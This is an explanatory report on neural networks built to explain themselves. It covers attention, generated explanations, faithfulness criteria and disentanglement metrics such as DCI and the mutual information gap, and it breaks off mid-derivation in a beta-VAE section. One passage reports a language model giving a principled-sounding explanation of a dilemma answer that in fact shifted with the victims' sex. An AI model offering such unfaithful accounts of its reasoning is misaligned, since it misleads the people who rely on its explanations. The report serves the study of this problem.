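# Neural Networks Built to Explain Themselves Through Disentangled Representations: How Complete and How Understandable Their Explanations Are

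## Networks designed to explain themselves, and two ways to judge their explanations

An explanation-producing network is a neural network whose designers chose its architecture or training to make its operation easier to explain. Such designs exist for image classifiers, image generators and language models. They are an alternative to the usual practice of training a network for accuracy alone and analysing it afterwards. Many rely on a disentangled representation, an internal code in which each number carries information about at most one property of the input, such as an object's size or position.

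A neural network turns an input into an output through many simple arithmetic steps. Its basic part is a unit, which is a single neuron or, in networks for images, a filter channel that applies the same calculation at every position in the image. A unit multiplies its incoming numbers by learned weights, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the sum, such as one that turns negative values into zero. Units form layers, and each layer works on the outputs of the layer before. The numbers a layer produces for a given photograph are the network's internal representation of the photograph at that layer. During training, an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights (the network's parameters) until the final outputs match the right answers on a large collection of examples.

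Anyone who has the network can look up every weight in it, but the network is still hard to understand, partly because of its size. According to *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018), the popular image classifier ResNet has about 50 million parameters and performs about ten billion operations on a single image. Even when grouped, these operations form about 100 layers with 64 to 2,048 channels each.

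The other difficulty is that ordinary training rewards only right answers, not internal parts that have a meaning. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trace most failures of explanation to this. As a result, a unit may well be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. Two networks with the same accuracy can also differ so much inside that they yield contradictory explanations for the same input.

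### What an explanation can be about

Gilpin and colleagues sorted the field by what an explanation describes. Explanations of processing show why a particular input led to a particular output, much as a programmer might trace a program line by line. One such method, LIME, makes small changes to a single input, records how the network's output changes, and fits a simple linear formula that approximates the network near that input. Another covers parts of an image in turn and maps the parts that mattered to the output.

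Explanations of representation describe the information a network holds, which is comparable to a program's data structures. A researcher might measure how well one unit locates a labelled concept, such as a texture or an object, or test whether a layer from a general image classifier also helps distinguish bird species.

The remaining class is the explanation-producing system, in which the explanation is part of the design. LIME and unit-by-unit studies, by contrast, are applied to an already trained network. Researchers disagree somewhat about what building in an explanation requires. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) counts an explanation as built in if the network delivers it together with the prediction, whereas after-the-fact methods use a separate explainer. In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues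 (2026) apply a stricter test, requiring the parts that a person can read to lie on the path of the computation, so that changing them changes the output. A classifier with a sentence-writer attached could meet the survey's definition but fail this test.

The plainest design that passes both is much older than modern neural networks. A generalized additive model, which statisticians introduced in the 1980s, computes

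$$F(x) = b + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$$

Here $b$ is a constant, and every other term depends on one input feature alone. A person can draw each of those terms as a curve, and the curves and the constant together are the whole model. This limits the model's expressive power, because the basic form cannot represent two features that matter only in combination.

### Attention, disentangled representations and generated sentences

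Gilpin and colleagues found three families of explanation-producing networks. In one, attention networks, the network learns a weight for each input or internal feature that controls how much of it reaches later layers. Nobody trains these weights to be readable, but they show where information passes, and people often present them as the reason for the output.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this on networks that classify text. One network rated a film review as negative, with a score of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its attention weights favoured the word "waste". Jain and Wallace then constructed weights that favoured "was" instead, and the score stayed at 0.01, so the two sets of weights can't both identify the word responsible. *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) objects that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the parameters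 that compute them, so the alternative weights may be ones the trained network would never produce.

That is a fair objection to the swapped maps, but it doesn't apply to a simpler result in the same work. When Jain and Wallace deleted words one at a time, the effect of each deletion correlated only weakly with the word's attention weight, at about 0.3 on film reviews. In a simpler network that averages words regardless of order, the correlation averaged about 0.375 higher across their datasets.

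An attention map may be accurate in one network and misleading in another. *CVTA* (2026), which describes a forecasting model for irregular time series, reports evidence that the model's attention map is accurate. Masking the three variables with the most attention raised the model's squared error by 0.0417, while masking those with the least had almost no effect.

The second family is disentangled representations, in which the individual numbers of the code describe meaningful and independent factors of variation, the properties that differ between data items and help to generate them. A disentangled code for pictures of faces might have one latent dimension for the angle of the head and another for the lighting. Gilpin and colleagues include two different kinds of network in this family, generative networks that learn such a code from data and image classifiers whose units each detect one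 coherent patch instead of a mixture.

Generated explanations are sentences. The system in *Generating Visual Explanations* (2016) labels a photograph as a Kentucky warbler "because this is a yellow bird with a black cheek patch". Once the classifier has chosen the label, another component takes it as an input and writes a sentence meant to fit both the picture and the species. The result can be readable because systems of this kind learn from large collections of human-written text, but it can still be unfaithful to how the classifier made its decision. The sentence could be the same even if the classifier had recognised the bird by the leaves behind it.

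Language models that explain their own answers in words raise the same worry. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. The model stayed on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the sexes were swapped.

Cases like that were the minority. Across 18 models, Mayne and colleagues had other models predict each model's answers to slightly altered questions, first without its explanation and then with it. The explanations gave 11 to 37 percent of the possible improvement in accuracy, so they do carry information. But depending on the model, about 5 to 15 percent of them led every predictor to the wrong answer. Training may help. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025)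 fine-tuned language models to describe their own internals, using established interpretability methods to supply the correct answers. They found that a model generally learned to describe itself better than a different model learned to describe it.

### Comprehensibility and completeness

Gilpin and colleagues proposed two standards for judging any explanation. Comprehensibility, which they call interpretability, is how well a person can understand and use an explanation. It depends as much on the person as on the explanation, since the description has to be simple enough and use words the reader understands. Completeness is how accurately, and in how many situations, the explanation lets someone predict the network's behaviour.

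Making an explanation more complete tends to make it harder to understand. A list of every operation and parameter in a network is a complete explanation of it, but for ResNet that list has 50 million learned numbers, and no one could use it to predict anything without running the network. The explanation "yellow bird with a black cheek patch" is easy to understand but gives little idea of how the classifier would treat the next photograph.

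Gilpin's lecture slides, *Explaining Explanations in AI*, left open whether such a trade-off can be proved. Rao (2025) gave a partial answer in *The Limits of AI Explainability*. Rao treats an explanation as a function $g$ that stands in for the model $f$, and measures the complexity of each by the length of the shortest program that computes it, written $K(g)$ and $K(f)$. If $K(g)$ is smaller than $K(f)$, then $g$ must differ from $f$ on at least one input, because two functions that agree on every input are the same function and so have the same complexity.

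The argument doesn't establish that the disagreement is large or that it falls on inputs that ever occur. Rao also shows that an explanation for a limited region can be much simpler than the model and still be accurate there. Rao treats program length as the mental effort that understanding requires. This seems the weakest part of the argument, because a very short program can be harder to understand than a long list of familiar facts.

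If a model is simple enough for people to follow, it serves as its own explanation, and, as *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) notes, nobody has to give up accuracy for simplicity. Explanation-producing networks are an attempt to partly achieve this by changing the model instead of the description.

Gilpin and colleagues give a warning about the first standard, drawn from Herman's *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (2017). Herman distinguishes descriptive explanations, which match the model as closely as their form allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some accuracy to suit the user. People trust explanations that fit what they already expect, so researchers who select methods by human ratings may favor explanations that match users' mistaken beliefs. Herman expects publication to amplify the effect, since later work copies whatever scored well.

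Gilpin and colleagues argue that it is unethical to increase users' trust with a simplified description whose limits they cannot understand. They propose offering descriptions at several levels of detail and judging a method across the whole range, from the simplest to the most complete. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) offered participants such a range, letting them choose explanations with at most 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts. Explanations with more concepts matched the model's predictions more often.

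### Five conditions, and a small example

Completeness, so defined, bundles together several properties that can come apart. Madsen and colleagues, who belong to the Guide Labs team and wrote their definitions for a language model named Steerling-8B, separated them. Their starting point is an explanation that divides the network's raw score for an output $y$ into contributions from named concepts and a remainder:

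$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y)$$

Here $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$, and $\rho(y)$ is the residual, the part that belongs to no named concept. A network is inherently interpretable under this definition if training makes it meet five conditions.

- Nativeness: the variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output.
- Agreement: the explanation predicts the effect of an intervention, such as setting one variable by hand, before anyone carries it out. The predicted and the observed change in the score may differ by no more than a stated tolerance $\xi$.
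- Validity: the network's training covered interventions of this kind, so the altered state is not foreign to it.
- Interpretation: the human description of each variable is accurate about what the variable encodes.
- Coverage: the named variables account for at least a stated fraction $\zeta$ of the prediction, and the explanation reports the residual openly.

Madsen and colleagues call the first three causal faithfulness and the last two semantic faithfulness. An invented example shows how independent they are. Suppose a small network scores photographs for "gull" from two named concepts, white plumage and long beak, plus a residual from a part of the network that has no labels. For one photograph the plumage value is 0.9, the beak value is 0.2 and the residual is 3.0:

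$$2 \times 0.9 + 1 \times 0.2 + 3.0 = 5.0$$

The two concepts are terms in the sum that produces the score, so nativeness holds. According to the explanation, plumage contributes 1.8 points, so setting it to zero should lower the score to 3.2. The score falls to exactly 3.2, so agreement holds with a tolerance of zero. Agreement would fail if the unlabelled residual also took the plumage value as an input. Setting plumage to zero might then also lower the residual to 2.2, and the score would drop by 2.6 instead of the predicted 1.8.

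Validity depends on the training data. If plumage always lay between 0 and 1 during training, zero is within the range the network was trained on. Setting plumage to 10 would still give an exact sum, 23.2, but the score would be meaningless because no training photograph ever produced that value.

Coverage is poor. The named concepts supply 2.0 of the 5.0 points, or 40 percent, and if the requirement is 80 percent the explanation fails it while every number in it is correct. (All the terms here are positive. With mixed signs, even computing a share needs some further convention.)

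Suppose a photograph shows a brown bird over a bright sea, and the plumage value comes out at 0.6. The explanation credits white plumage with 1.2 points, although the bird has no white plumage. Interventions on the variable still behave exactly as predicted, but the interpretation is wrong because of what researchers call leakage, in which a concept's value carries information beyond what its name describes.

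An outside analyst could also fit a separate formula to the finished network and get the same 1.8, 0.2 and 3.0. That formula might predict the network's output well on every photograph the analyst tries. But editing the formula's plumage term would not change the network, so the formula lacks nativeness.

### Which tests researchers apply

Gilpin and colleagues suggested two ways to evaluate explanation-producing systems. In human evaluation, people judge whether an explanation is reasonable, or researchers check it against human data, for instance by comparing a network's attention with where people looked. In bias detection, researchers check whether an explanation reveals a shortcut that the network is known to depend on. Gilpin and colleagues list completeness relative to the original model only for explanations of processing, such as LIME's stand-in formula, presumably because a built-in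 explanation, unlike a stand-in, has no second model to compare it with.

This leaves agreement and coverage largely untested. Bias detection tests faithfulness, but only for the one dependence the researchers already know about. Asking people whether an explanation seems reasonable doesn't test faithfulness at all. Gilpin and colleagues recognised that an odd explanation may accurately describe odd reasoning, and that an unfaithful system can give a sensible explanation for a decision made on bad grounds. They accepted that a human study could have people predict the network's outputs, which would measure completeness. Eight years later, Gao and colleagues still found no accepted way to measure how complete or how usable a built-in explanation is.

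Even human evaluation is rare. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers and found 128 that tested their explanations on people, about 0.7 percent. A keyword search will miss some studies, but they point out that a tenfold undercount would still leave the figure at 7 percent. Some researchers said they omitted the test because their system was explainable by design. When researchers do test explanations on people, the results support Herman's concern. Participants in the study behind *HIVE* (2021), a framework for testing visual explanations, found 60 percent of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing.

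Comparison with human data has the same weakness. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained a classifier of brain scans with an extra objective that keeps its heatmaps consistent when the image is flipped or cropped. The hottest point then fell inside the tumour in 36 percent of cases, up from 27 percent. But of three faithfulness tests, which alter the image and measure the effect on the output, one improved, one got worse and one did not change. The study used only one dataset and one random seed. *CAMAL* (2026), by contrast, reports better faithfulness when attention is trained on outlines of the relevant objects. Removing the most attended pixels lowered the model's confidence faster than in the comparison models. A better match with human expectations may therefore come with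 or without better faithfulness, and only an intervention on the network can determine which.

Gilpin and colleagues proposed a test for disentangled representations that needs no human judges. Researchers generate artificial data from factors they chose, then check whether the network's representation recovers those factors. A network could pass this test perfectly even if a later layer ignores half of the recovered dimensions when making a decision.

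## What a disentangled representation is and how disentanglement is scored

Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017) published *dSprites*, a dataset of 737,280 small black-and-white pictures for testing whether a representation recovers known factors. Each picture shows one white shape, and five factors vary: shape (square, ellipse or heart), size (6 values), rotation (40 values), and horizontal and vertical position (32 values each). Every combination occurs exactly once, so knowing one factor doesn't help predict the others. Hearts, for instance, are no larger on average than squares.

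Zhang and Sugiyama (2023), in *Enriching Disentanglement*, give an exact definition of the central property, which they call modularity. Write the five factors of a picture as $v = (v_1, \dots, v_5)$. A generator $g$ turns the factors into a picture, and the encoder $f$, which is the network under test, turns the picture into a code, meaning the full list of latent dimensions. Chaining the two gives a function $m(v) = f(g(v))$ from factors to code. The representation is disentangled if, apart from the order of the dimensions, this function splits into separate functions of single factors:

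$$m(v) = \big(m_1(v_1),\, m_2(v_2),\, \dots,\, m_5(v_5)\big)$$

Suppose there are two factors, each either 0 or 1, and an encoder maps (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) to (1,2), (3,4), (5,6) and (7,8). This code is entangled because changing only the second factor moves the first number from 1 to 3. If the four codes are instead (5,2), (5,9), (7,2) and (7,9), the first number depends only on the first factor and the second number only on the second factor.

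An encoder that outputs the same numbers for every picture also satisfies the formula for disentanglement, so disentanglement alone is of little use. Zhang and Sugiyama therefore add informativeness as a separate requirement, meaning that different factor values must produce different codes.

Compactness is also separate from disentanglement. Each $m_i$ may fill several latent dimensions, and sometimes it should. In *Measuring Disentanglement*, Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2020) give the example of an angle. A single number for rotation has to jump from its highest value to its lowest when the shape completes a full turn, whereas a sine and a cosine together change smoothly throughout the turn. A code that uses both is disentangled but not compact, and Carbonneau and colleagues consider compactness the less important property in many applications.

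### Independence, sparsity and single meanings

Disentanglement is easy to confuse with statistical independence, but a representation can have either property without the other. Suppose size $a$ and horizontal position $b$ are independent and, unlike in dSprites, each follows a bell curve of the same width. The latent dimensions $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$ are then also independent of each other, but both mix size with position. Conversely, in a set of fruit photographs, an example from Carbonneau and colleagues, colour depends on the type of fruit. A code with one dimension for type and one for colour represents the two factors separately, but its dimensions are statistically dependent because the factors are.

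A code is sparse when few of its latent dimensions are active at once. For example, a code could have 18 dimensions, one for each pairing of a dSprites shape with a size, with only the matching dimension nonzero. This code is very sparse but not disentangled, because every dimension depends on two factors. A code that lists the five dSprites factors is disentangled and may contain no zeros.

A unit can have a single clear meaning and still be entangled. For example, a unit that gives the sprite's distance from the centre of the picture is not polysemantic, and most people would understand it at once. But it is entangled with respect to the five dSprites factors, because it carries information about two of them, horizontal and vertical position.

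Long before neural networks could separate factors, statisticians worked on the problem with linear methods. Principal component analysis finds uncorrelated directions in the data, starting with the direction of greatest variation. Independent component analysis recovers independent signals from linear mixtures of them, such as several voices from several microphones. It works only if at most one signal follows a bell curve, and the example of $a$ and $b$ shows why. Non-negative matrix factorisation splits data such as pixel brightnesses into parts that add up but never cancel. Pictures are hard for all of these methods. For instance, a weighted sum of pixels may rise as a sprite moves right, but it rises faster for a large sprite than for a small one, so it mixes position with size.

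### DCI: disentanglement, completeness and informativeness

Real networks are rarely perfectly disentangled, so researchers want a score. The DCI framework, from Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, starts by training one simple predictor per factor. Each predictor estimates its factor from the whole code, and its inner parameters show how much it relied on each latent dimension. This gives a table of importances in which $R_{ij}$ is the importance of dimension $i$ for predicting factor $j$. Dividing each row by its sum gives shares $P_{ij}$. With $K$ factors, the disentanglement of dimension $i$ is

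$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{K} P_{ij} \log_K P_{ij}$$

The sum is the negative entropy of the shares, a measure of how evenly they spread. If a dimension matters for one factor only, $D_i$ is 1. With two factors and shares of 0.9 and 0.1,

$$D_i = 1 + 0.9 \log_2 0.9 + 0.1 \log_2 0.1 \approx 1 - 0.137 - 0.332 = 0.53$$

A fairly small impurity thus costs almost half the score, and an even split gives $1 - 0.5 - 0.5 = 0$.

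These values hold only for two factors, because the base of the logarithm is the number of factors. With the five factors of dSprites, a dimension with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 scores about 0.80, and an even split between two factors still scores 0.57. Two DCI scores are therefore hard to compare unless the numbers of factors match. The score for the whole code is an average over dimensions, weighted by each dimension's total importance, so unused dimensions hardly affect it.

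The second part of DCI measures whether one latent dimension is enough to predict a given factor, by applying the same calculation to the columns of the table. Eastwood and Williams call this "completeness", but this report calls it compactness because Gilpin and colleagues use "completeness" for an unrelated property of explanations. The third part, informativeness, is the error of the predictors, which can be high even when a code scores 1 for disentanglement.

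The choice of predictor affects all three scores. Eastwood and Williams tested several methods on computer-drawn teapots that varied in two viewing angles and three colour values. Principal component analysis scored 0.29 for disentanglement with a linear predictor and 0.50 with a random forest, which averages many decision trees. InfoGAN, a generative network, scored 0.75 and 0.91 with the same two predictors. *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (2023) reports that DCI scores from tree-based predictors are highly sensitive to settings such as tree depth, and that some earlier work had not tuned these settings.

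### The mutual information gap

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, wanted a score that needs no trained predictor. They used mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, measured here in bits. For each factor, they find the latent dimension with the most information about it and the runner-up, and take the difference. Dividing by the factor's entropy $H(v_k)$, the total uncertainty about it, puts the result between 0 and 1. The mutual information gap is the average over all $K$ factors:

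$$\mathrm{MIG} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{I(z_{\text{best}}; v_k) - I(z_{\text{next}}; v_k)}{H(v_k)}$$

A factor with two equally common values has an entropy of one bit. If the best dimension carries 0.8 bits about it and the next best carries 0.3, the factor contributes $(0.8 - 0.3)/1 = 0.5$. The shape factor in dSprites has three equally common values and an entropy of about 1.58 bits, so the same difference of 0.5 bits would contribute only 0.32.

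Chen and colleagues used a gap instead of the highest value alone for two reasons. The gap shrinks when latent dimensions mix factors, because several of them then tend to carry similar amounts of information about the same factor. It also shrinks when a second dimension repeats the first, a repetition they considered unnecessary.

But the gap fails to detect a simple kind of entanglement. Suppose one latent dimension takes four values, one for each combination of two independent one-bit factors, and the other dimensions carry no information. That dimension carries a full bit about each factor, so the gap is a perfect 1, while DCI disentanglement is 0. *FAVAE* (2019) reports this problem on simulated reaching movements, where strong pressure on the network to compress gathered all the factors into one dimension and the gap became large.

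Copying a factor has the opposite effect. When Carbonneau and colleagues scored codes that held identical copies of each factor in two dimensions, the mutual information gap was 0 and DCI disentanglement was 1. The gap was also 0 when a sine and a cosine represented each angle, an arrangement that is preferable for many applications. The gap measures compactness, although researchers often use it to measure disentanglement.

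Noise also lowers the gap, even when it mixes no factors. Carbonneau and colleagues found this by gradually adding noise to a perfectly disentangled code, and *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations* (2024) found the same. Many generative networks introduce noise by assigning each picture a mean and a spread for every latent dimension and then drawing a value at random. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (2026) got a lower gap from these random values than from the means. Published figures may use either, so they are not always comparable.

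### When the scores mislead

*Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic study of such failures. It mainly covers research on identifiability, the study of when data and assumptions fix the learned representation up to harmless changes. Of 62 papers from that field, 25 used the mean correlation coefficient, which pairs each factor with one latent dimension and averages the strengths of the correlations. Nine used $R^2$, the share of the factors' variation that a predictor can explain from the whole code. Two used DCI, and none used the mutual information gap.

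Joshi and colleagues did not train any networks. They wrote down each code as a formula, so that they knew exactly how it related to the factors and could blame any wrong score on the measure. With independent factors and exactly one latent dimension per factor, they consider mean correlation, $R^2$ and DCI disentanglement reliable. The mutual information gap stayed below 1 for a perfect code even there. Outside these conditions, all the measures failed somewhere:

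| Data and code | Score too high | Score too low |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated factors, mixed in the code | Mean correlation | DCI disentanglement |
| Correlated factors, separate in the code | | Mutual information gap |
| Independent factors missing from the code | Mean correlation; DCI disentanglement (in theory) | |
| Missing factor that two others determine | | $R^2$; DCI disentanglement |
| More dimensions than factors, all linear mixtures | DCI disentanglement; mean correlation | |
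| Each factor spread over several dimensions | | Mean correlation; mutual information gap |
| Random code, few samples | Mean correlation; mutual information gap; DCI disentanglement (moderately) | |

Correlated factors raise the mean correlation because a dimension that mixes two of them correlates strongly with both. Joshi and colleagues derive a formula for a case with three factors. The code holds one factor exactly, but its other two dimensions both hold the sum of the remaining two factors, so the difference between those factors is lost. If $\rho$ is the correlation between them, the score is

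$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{3}\left(1 + 2\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}\right)$$

With uncorrelated factors this gives 0.80, which is already high for a code this entangled. At a correlation of 0.9 it gives 0.98, although the code is just as entangled.

DCI disentanglement distinguishes a mixed code from a separate one better, but it drops to nearly 0 for even moderate mixing. Although an entangled code should score low, a code that mixes the factors but preserves all their information then scores much like one that has lost them. The mutual information gap has a worse problem, because correlation lowers it even for a perfect code. With five or more factors, it fell from about 0.8 to about 0.2 as the correlation rose from 0 to 0.99.

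Missing factors don't affect the mean correlation, because it averages only over matched pairs. It stayed at 1.0 when the code held just one factor out of ten. For DCI disentanglement, Joshi and colleagues report conflicting results. They prove that with unlimited data the score approaches 1 however many independent factors are missing, because a missing factor gets no importance and so no weight. But in one of their experiments, with 1,000 samples, the score fell steadily as more factors went missing, perhaps because the predictors assigned some importance to chance patterns. In either case, the informativeness part of DCI would reveal the loss, which is a good reason to publish all three parts.

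A code can omit a factor without losing information if the other factors determine it. In an electrical circuit, the voltage follows from the current and the resistance, so a code with only those two is as informative as one with all three. None of the measures accounted for this kind of redundancy, though $R^2$ and DCI disentanglement handled cases where the missing factor depended on just one other.

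Extra latent dimensions can make disentanglement scores too high or too low. When every dimension was a linear mixture of the factors, DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 dimensions per factor to about 0.80 with ten, although the code was no less entangled. When each factor had its own group of dimensions, such as a sine and a cosine, the mean correlation fell from about 0.85 with two dimensions per factor to 0.65 with ten, because no single dimension is enough to recover the factor. DCI disentanglement correctly stayed close to 1 for these codes.

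The last row of the table is about sample size. With many dimensions and few samples, some dimension will correlate with a factor by chance, and mean correlation is calculated from the strongest matches. It reached 0.83 for pure noise when there were half as many dimensions as samples. Joshi and colleagues advise against trusting it when the ratio of dimensions to samples is above about 0.1. The ratio is around ten when a language model's layer of 4,096 dimensions is scored on a few hundred samples. They also recommend always computing the score of a random code of the same size as a baseline.

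$R^2$ performs best in this study, with scores near 0 for noise and little sensitivity to correlation. This is partly because it measures something easier to achieve than disentanglement, namely whether a predictor can recover the factors from the code as a whole. Even a thoroughly mixed code can score 1, so $R^2$ cannot replace a measure of disentanglement.

The study does not cover discrete factors or codes with random values. Both are common in this field. Shape in dSprites is discrete, and the most commonly scored generative networks draw their codes at random. The failures in the table probably also occur in these cases, but their sizes may differ.

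### How far the measures agree

The same code can receive very different scores depending on the metric. Carbonneau and colleagues considered a code in which each latent dimension mixes two factors equally and each factor appears in two dimensions. Its mutual information gap is 0 because the two best dimensions for any factor are equally good. With eight factors, the DCI formula gives 0.67. An older measure, which tests whether a classifier can tell which factor the researchers held constant across pairs of pictures, gives the code a perfect score.

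The measures agree better on codes from trained networks, which are less contrived. In *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) trained more than 14,000 generative networks on eight datasets and compared seven measures. Most measures ranked the networks similarly on dSprites and two of its variants, and the rankings from DCI disentanglement and the mutual information gap were among the most similar. The measures agreed only mildly on the other datasets. One measure, which like DCI disentanglement is meant to detect dimensions that depend on several factors, mostly did not correlate with the rest.

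Even the close pair, the mutual information gap and DCI disentanglement, could rank individual networks differently. Locatello and colleagues show two networks whose latent dimensions look about equally well separated in the pictures they produce. The first scored 0.66 on the mutual information gap and 0.77 on DCI disentanglement, and the second scored 0.33 and 0.94.

Some of the agreement also seems to come from how each measure estimates the link between factors and dimensions. When Locatello and colleagues gave all the scoring rules the same table of links, the mutual information gap agreed more closely with DCI's compactness score than with its disentanglement score, as expected from the gap's formula. They recommend DCI's method for turning the table into a score, ideally applied to both a predictor-based table and a mutual-information table.

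The choice of measure can also affect which network a researcher keeps. Locatello and colleagues used one measure to select training settings, then compared them with randomly chosen settings in a new training run on the same dataset. The selected settings did at least as well as the random ones in 81.9 percent of trials when scored with the same measure, but in only 62.1 percent when scored with a different one. Carbonneau and colleagues used each measure to rank 36 versions of one network on two other image datasets. The rankings often agreed only weakly, and some were negatively correlated.

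### Known factors and no human judge

All of these scores compare a code with a list of known factors. Locatello and colleagues found them fairly stable when they used 10,000 labelled pictures and much less so with 100. For dSprites the labels cost nothing, because a program drew the pictures. For ordinary photographs someone has to supply them, and for much other data nobody knows what the factors are. A researcher who did have the labels could simply use them in training, and without them Locatello and colleagues found no dependable way to pick out the well-disentangled networks. (They also prove that data alone cannot determine the factors.)

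A disentanglement score depends on which factors the researchers choose to list. A network that describes a sprite's position by its distance and direction from the centre is entangled if the listed factors are horizontal and vertical position, but it could score perfectly if they are distance and direction. Joshi and colleagues make this point with the electrical circuit, where different sets of quantities describe the same state equally well and the choice between them depends only on the purpose.

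No person takes part in the scoring either, because Eastwood and Williams wanted to replace visual inspection by a "human arbiter", the usual method until then. A representation can therefore score perfectly and still be hard for people to understand. Suppose the values of a latent dimension correspond to the 32 horizontal positions of a sprite, but in a scrambled order. The dimension carries all the information about horizontal position and none about anything else, so horizontal position contributes a full 1 to the mutual information gap, and a tree-based predictor with enough data can learn the scrambled order for DCI. A person who slowly increased the value would see the sprite jump back and forth across the picture, and only tests with people would register that as a fault.

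## Training generative networks to separate factors

Many of the networks that researchers score on dSprites are variational autoencoders, generative networks that Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced in 2013. A variational autoencoder learns to compress each picture into a short code and reconstruct the picture from it. The training pictures come without labels for the factors, so any separation between the factors has to come from the training objective.

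The encoder takes a picture $x$ and outputs two numbers for every latent dimension, a mean $\mu_j$ and a spread $\sigma_j$. The value that enters the code is a random draw around the mean:

$$z_j = \mu_j + \sigma_j \varepsilon_j$$

Here $\varepsilon_j$ is fresh noise drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A second network, the decoder, computes a new picture from the code. *β-VAE* (Higgins, Matthey and colleagues, 2017) used a code of ten latent dimensions for dSprites. Its encoder had two layers of 1,200 units each, and its decoder had three such layers and then one output for each of the 4,096 pixels.

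Training adjusts both networks to maximise an objective with two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term rewards reconstruction. It is high when the decoder, given a code drawn for the picture, assigns a high probability to the picture's actual pixels. The second term is a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution $q(z|x)$ is from a fixed distribution $p(z)$, the standard bell curve in every dimension. For one latent dimension the penalty is

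$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_j^2\big)$$

A dimension with mean 1.5 and spread 0.2 adds about 2.25 nats to the penalty (a nat is about 1.44 bits). A dimension with mean 0 and spread 1 adds nothing, but it contains only noise if the encoder outputs those two numbers for every picture. Precise values therefore improve the reconstruction but raise the penalty, and training balances the two.

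### Multiplying the penalty by β

Higgins and colleagues, who worked at Google DeepMind, changed one thing. They multiplied the penalty by a number $\beta$, usually greater than 1:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

They expected a larger $\beta$ to help because it limits how much information the code can hold, which favours an efficient description of the picture, and because it pulls the code towards a distribution whose dimensions are independent.

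Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) argued in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* that a strong penalty makes the encoder's distributions for different pictures overlap. A value could then often have come from either of two pictures, and the decoder may reconstruct the wrong one. These errors are smallest when neighbouring codes belong to similar pictures. They tested this on pictures of a blurred spot that varied only in its horizontal and vertical position. With $\beta = 1$, the network spread the two factors over four dimensions, and at some points a small change in a value made the spot jump or produced two spots. With $\beta = 150$, it used two dimensions, and the spot moved smoothly.

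Smoothness alone doesn't align the dimensions with the factors, because a code that mixes two factors can be just as smooth. Burgess and colleagues suggest that the alignment arises because some factors affect the reconstruction more than others. If a sprite is a few pixels out of place, the reconstruction is very poor, whereas a small error in size matters less, so position should get less noise. The encoder sets one noise level per dimension, so it can give two factors different amounts of noise only by keeping them in different dimensions.

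To check how much the factors differ in importance, they trained a simplified network to draw dSprites from the true factors, with adjustable noise on each. At a total capacity of 3.1 nats, the network drew only position correctly. It also got size right at 7.3 nats, shape at 15.4 and rotation at 23.8. This supports the idea that factors differ in importance, but it doesn't test separation, since every factor had its own channel from the start. Differences in importance also don't explain why horizontal and vertical position should end up in separate dimensions, because the two matter equally. Higgins and colleagues found that this happens very often in practice but isn't guaranteed.

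In 2017, β-VAE outperformed three other methods on the test described earlier, in which a classifier has to identify the factor that stayed constant across pairs of pictures. On dSprites, it scored 99.2 percent with $\beta = 4$, compared with 84.9 percent for principal component analysis, 73.5 percent for InfoGAN and 61.6 percent for an ordinary variational autoencoder. On computer-drawn chairs, β-VAE found separate dimensions for viewing angle, width and leg style, and it could draw an armchair on a round office-chair base, a combination that was not in the training data.

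The score of 99.2 percent does not prove that the code captures every factor. Kim and Mnih (2018) pointed out in *Disentangling by Factorising* that the measure can reach 100 percent even when the code omits one factor. If every dimension for the other factors varies across the pairs, the classifier can infer that the researchers held the missing factor constant. In their example on dSprites, which left shape out of the test, a β-VAE used three dimensions for horizontal position, vertical position and size, ignored rotation, and still got a perfect score.

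### How a factor vanishes from the code

Higgins and colleagues noticed that a high $\beta$ blurs the reconstructions and removes some factors, particularly those that change few pixels. An invented example shows why. Suppose pictures vary in two independent factors, position and rotation, each with a standard normal distribution and its own latent dimension. The decoder is linear, and the reconstruction term is minus half the squared error. A factor contributes variance $A$ to the pixels, say 50 for position and 3 for rotation, since moving a shape changes more pixels than turning it.

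The encoder can make a dimension more or less noisy. Let $t$ be the share of a factor's variance that the decoder fails to recover. The cheapest encoder that achieves this share pays an average penalty of $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1/t)$ nats, so training minimises

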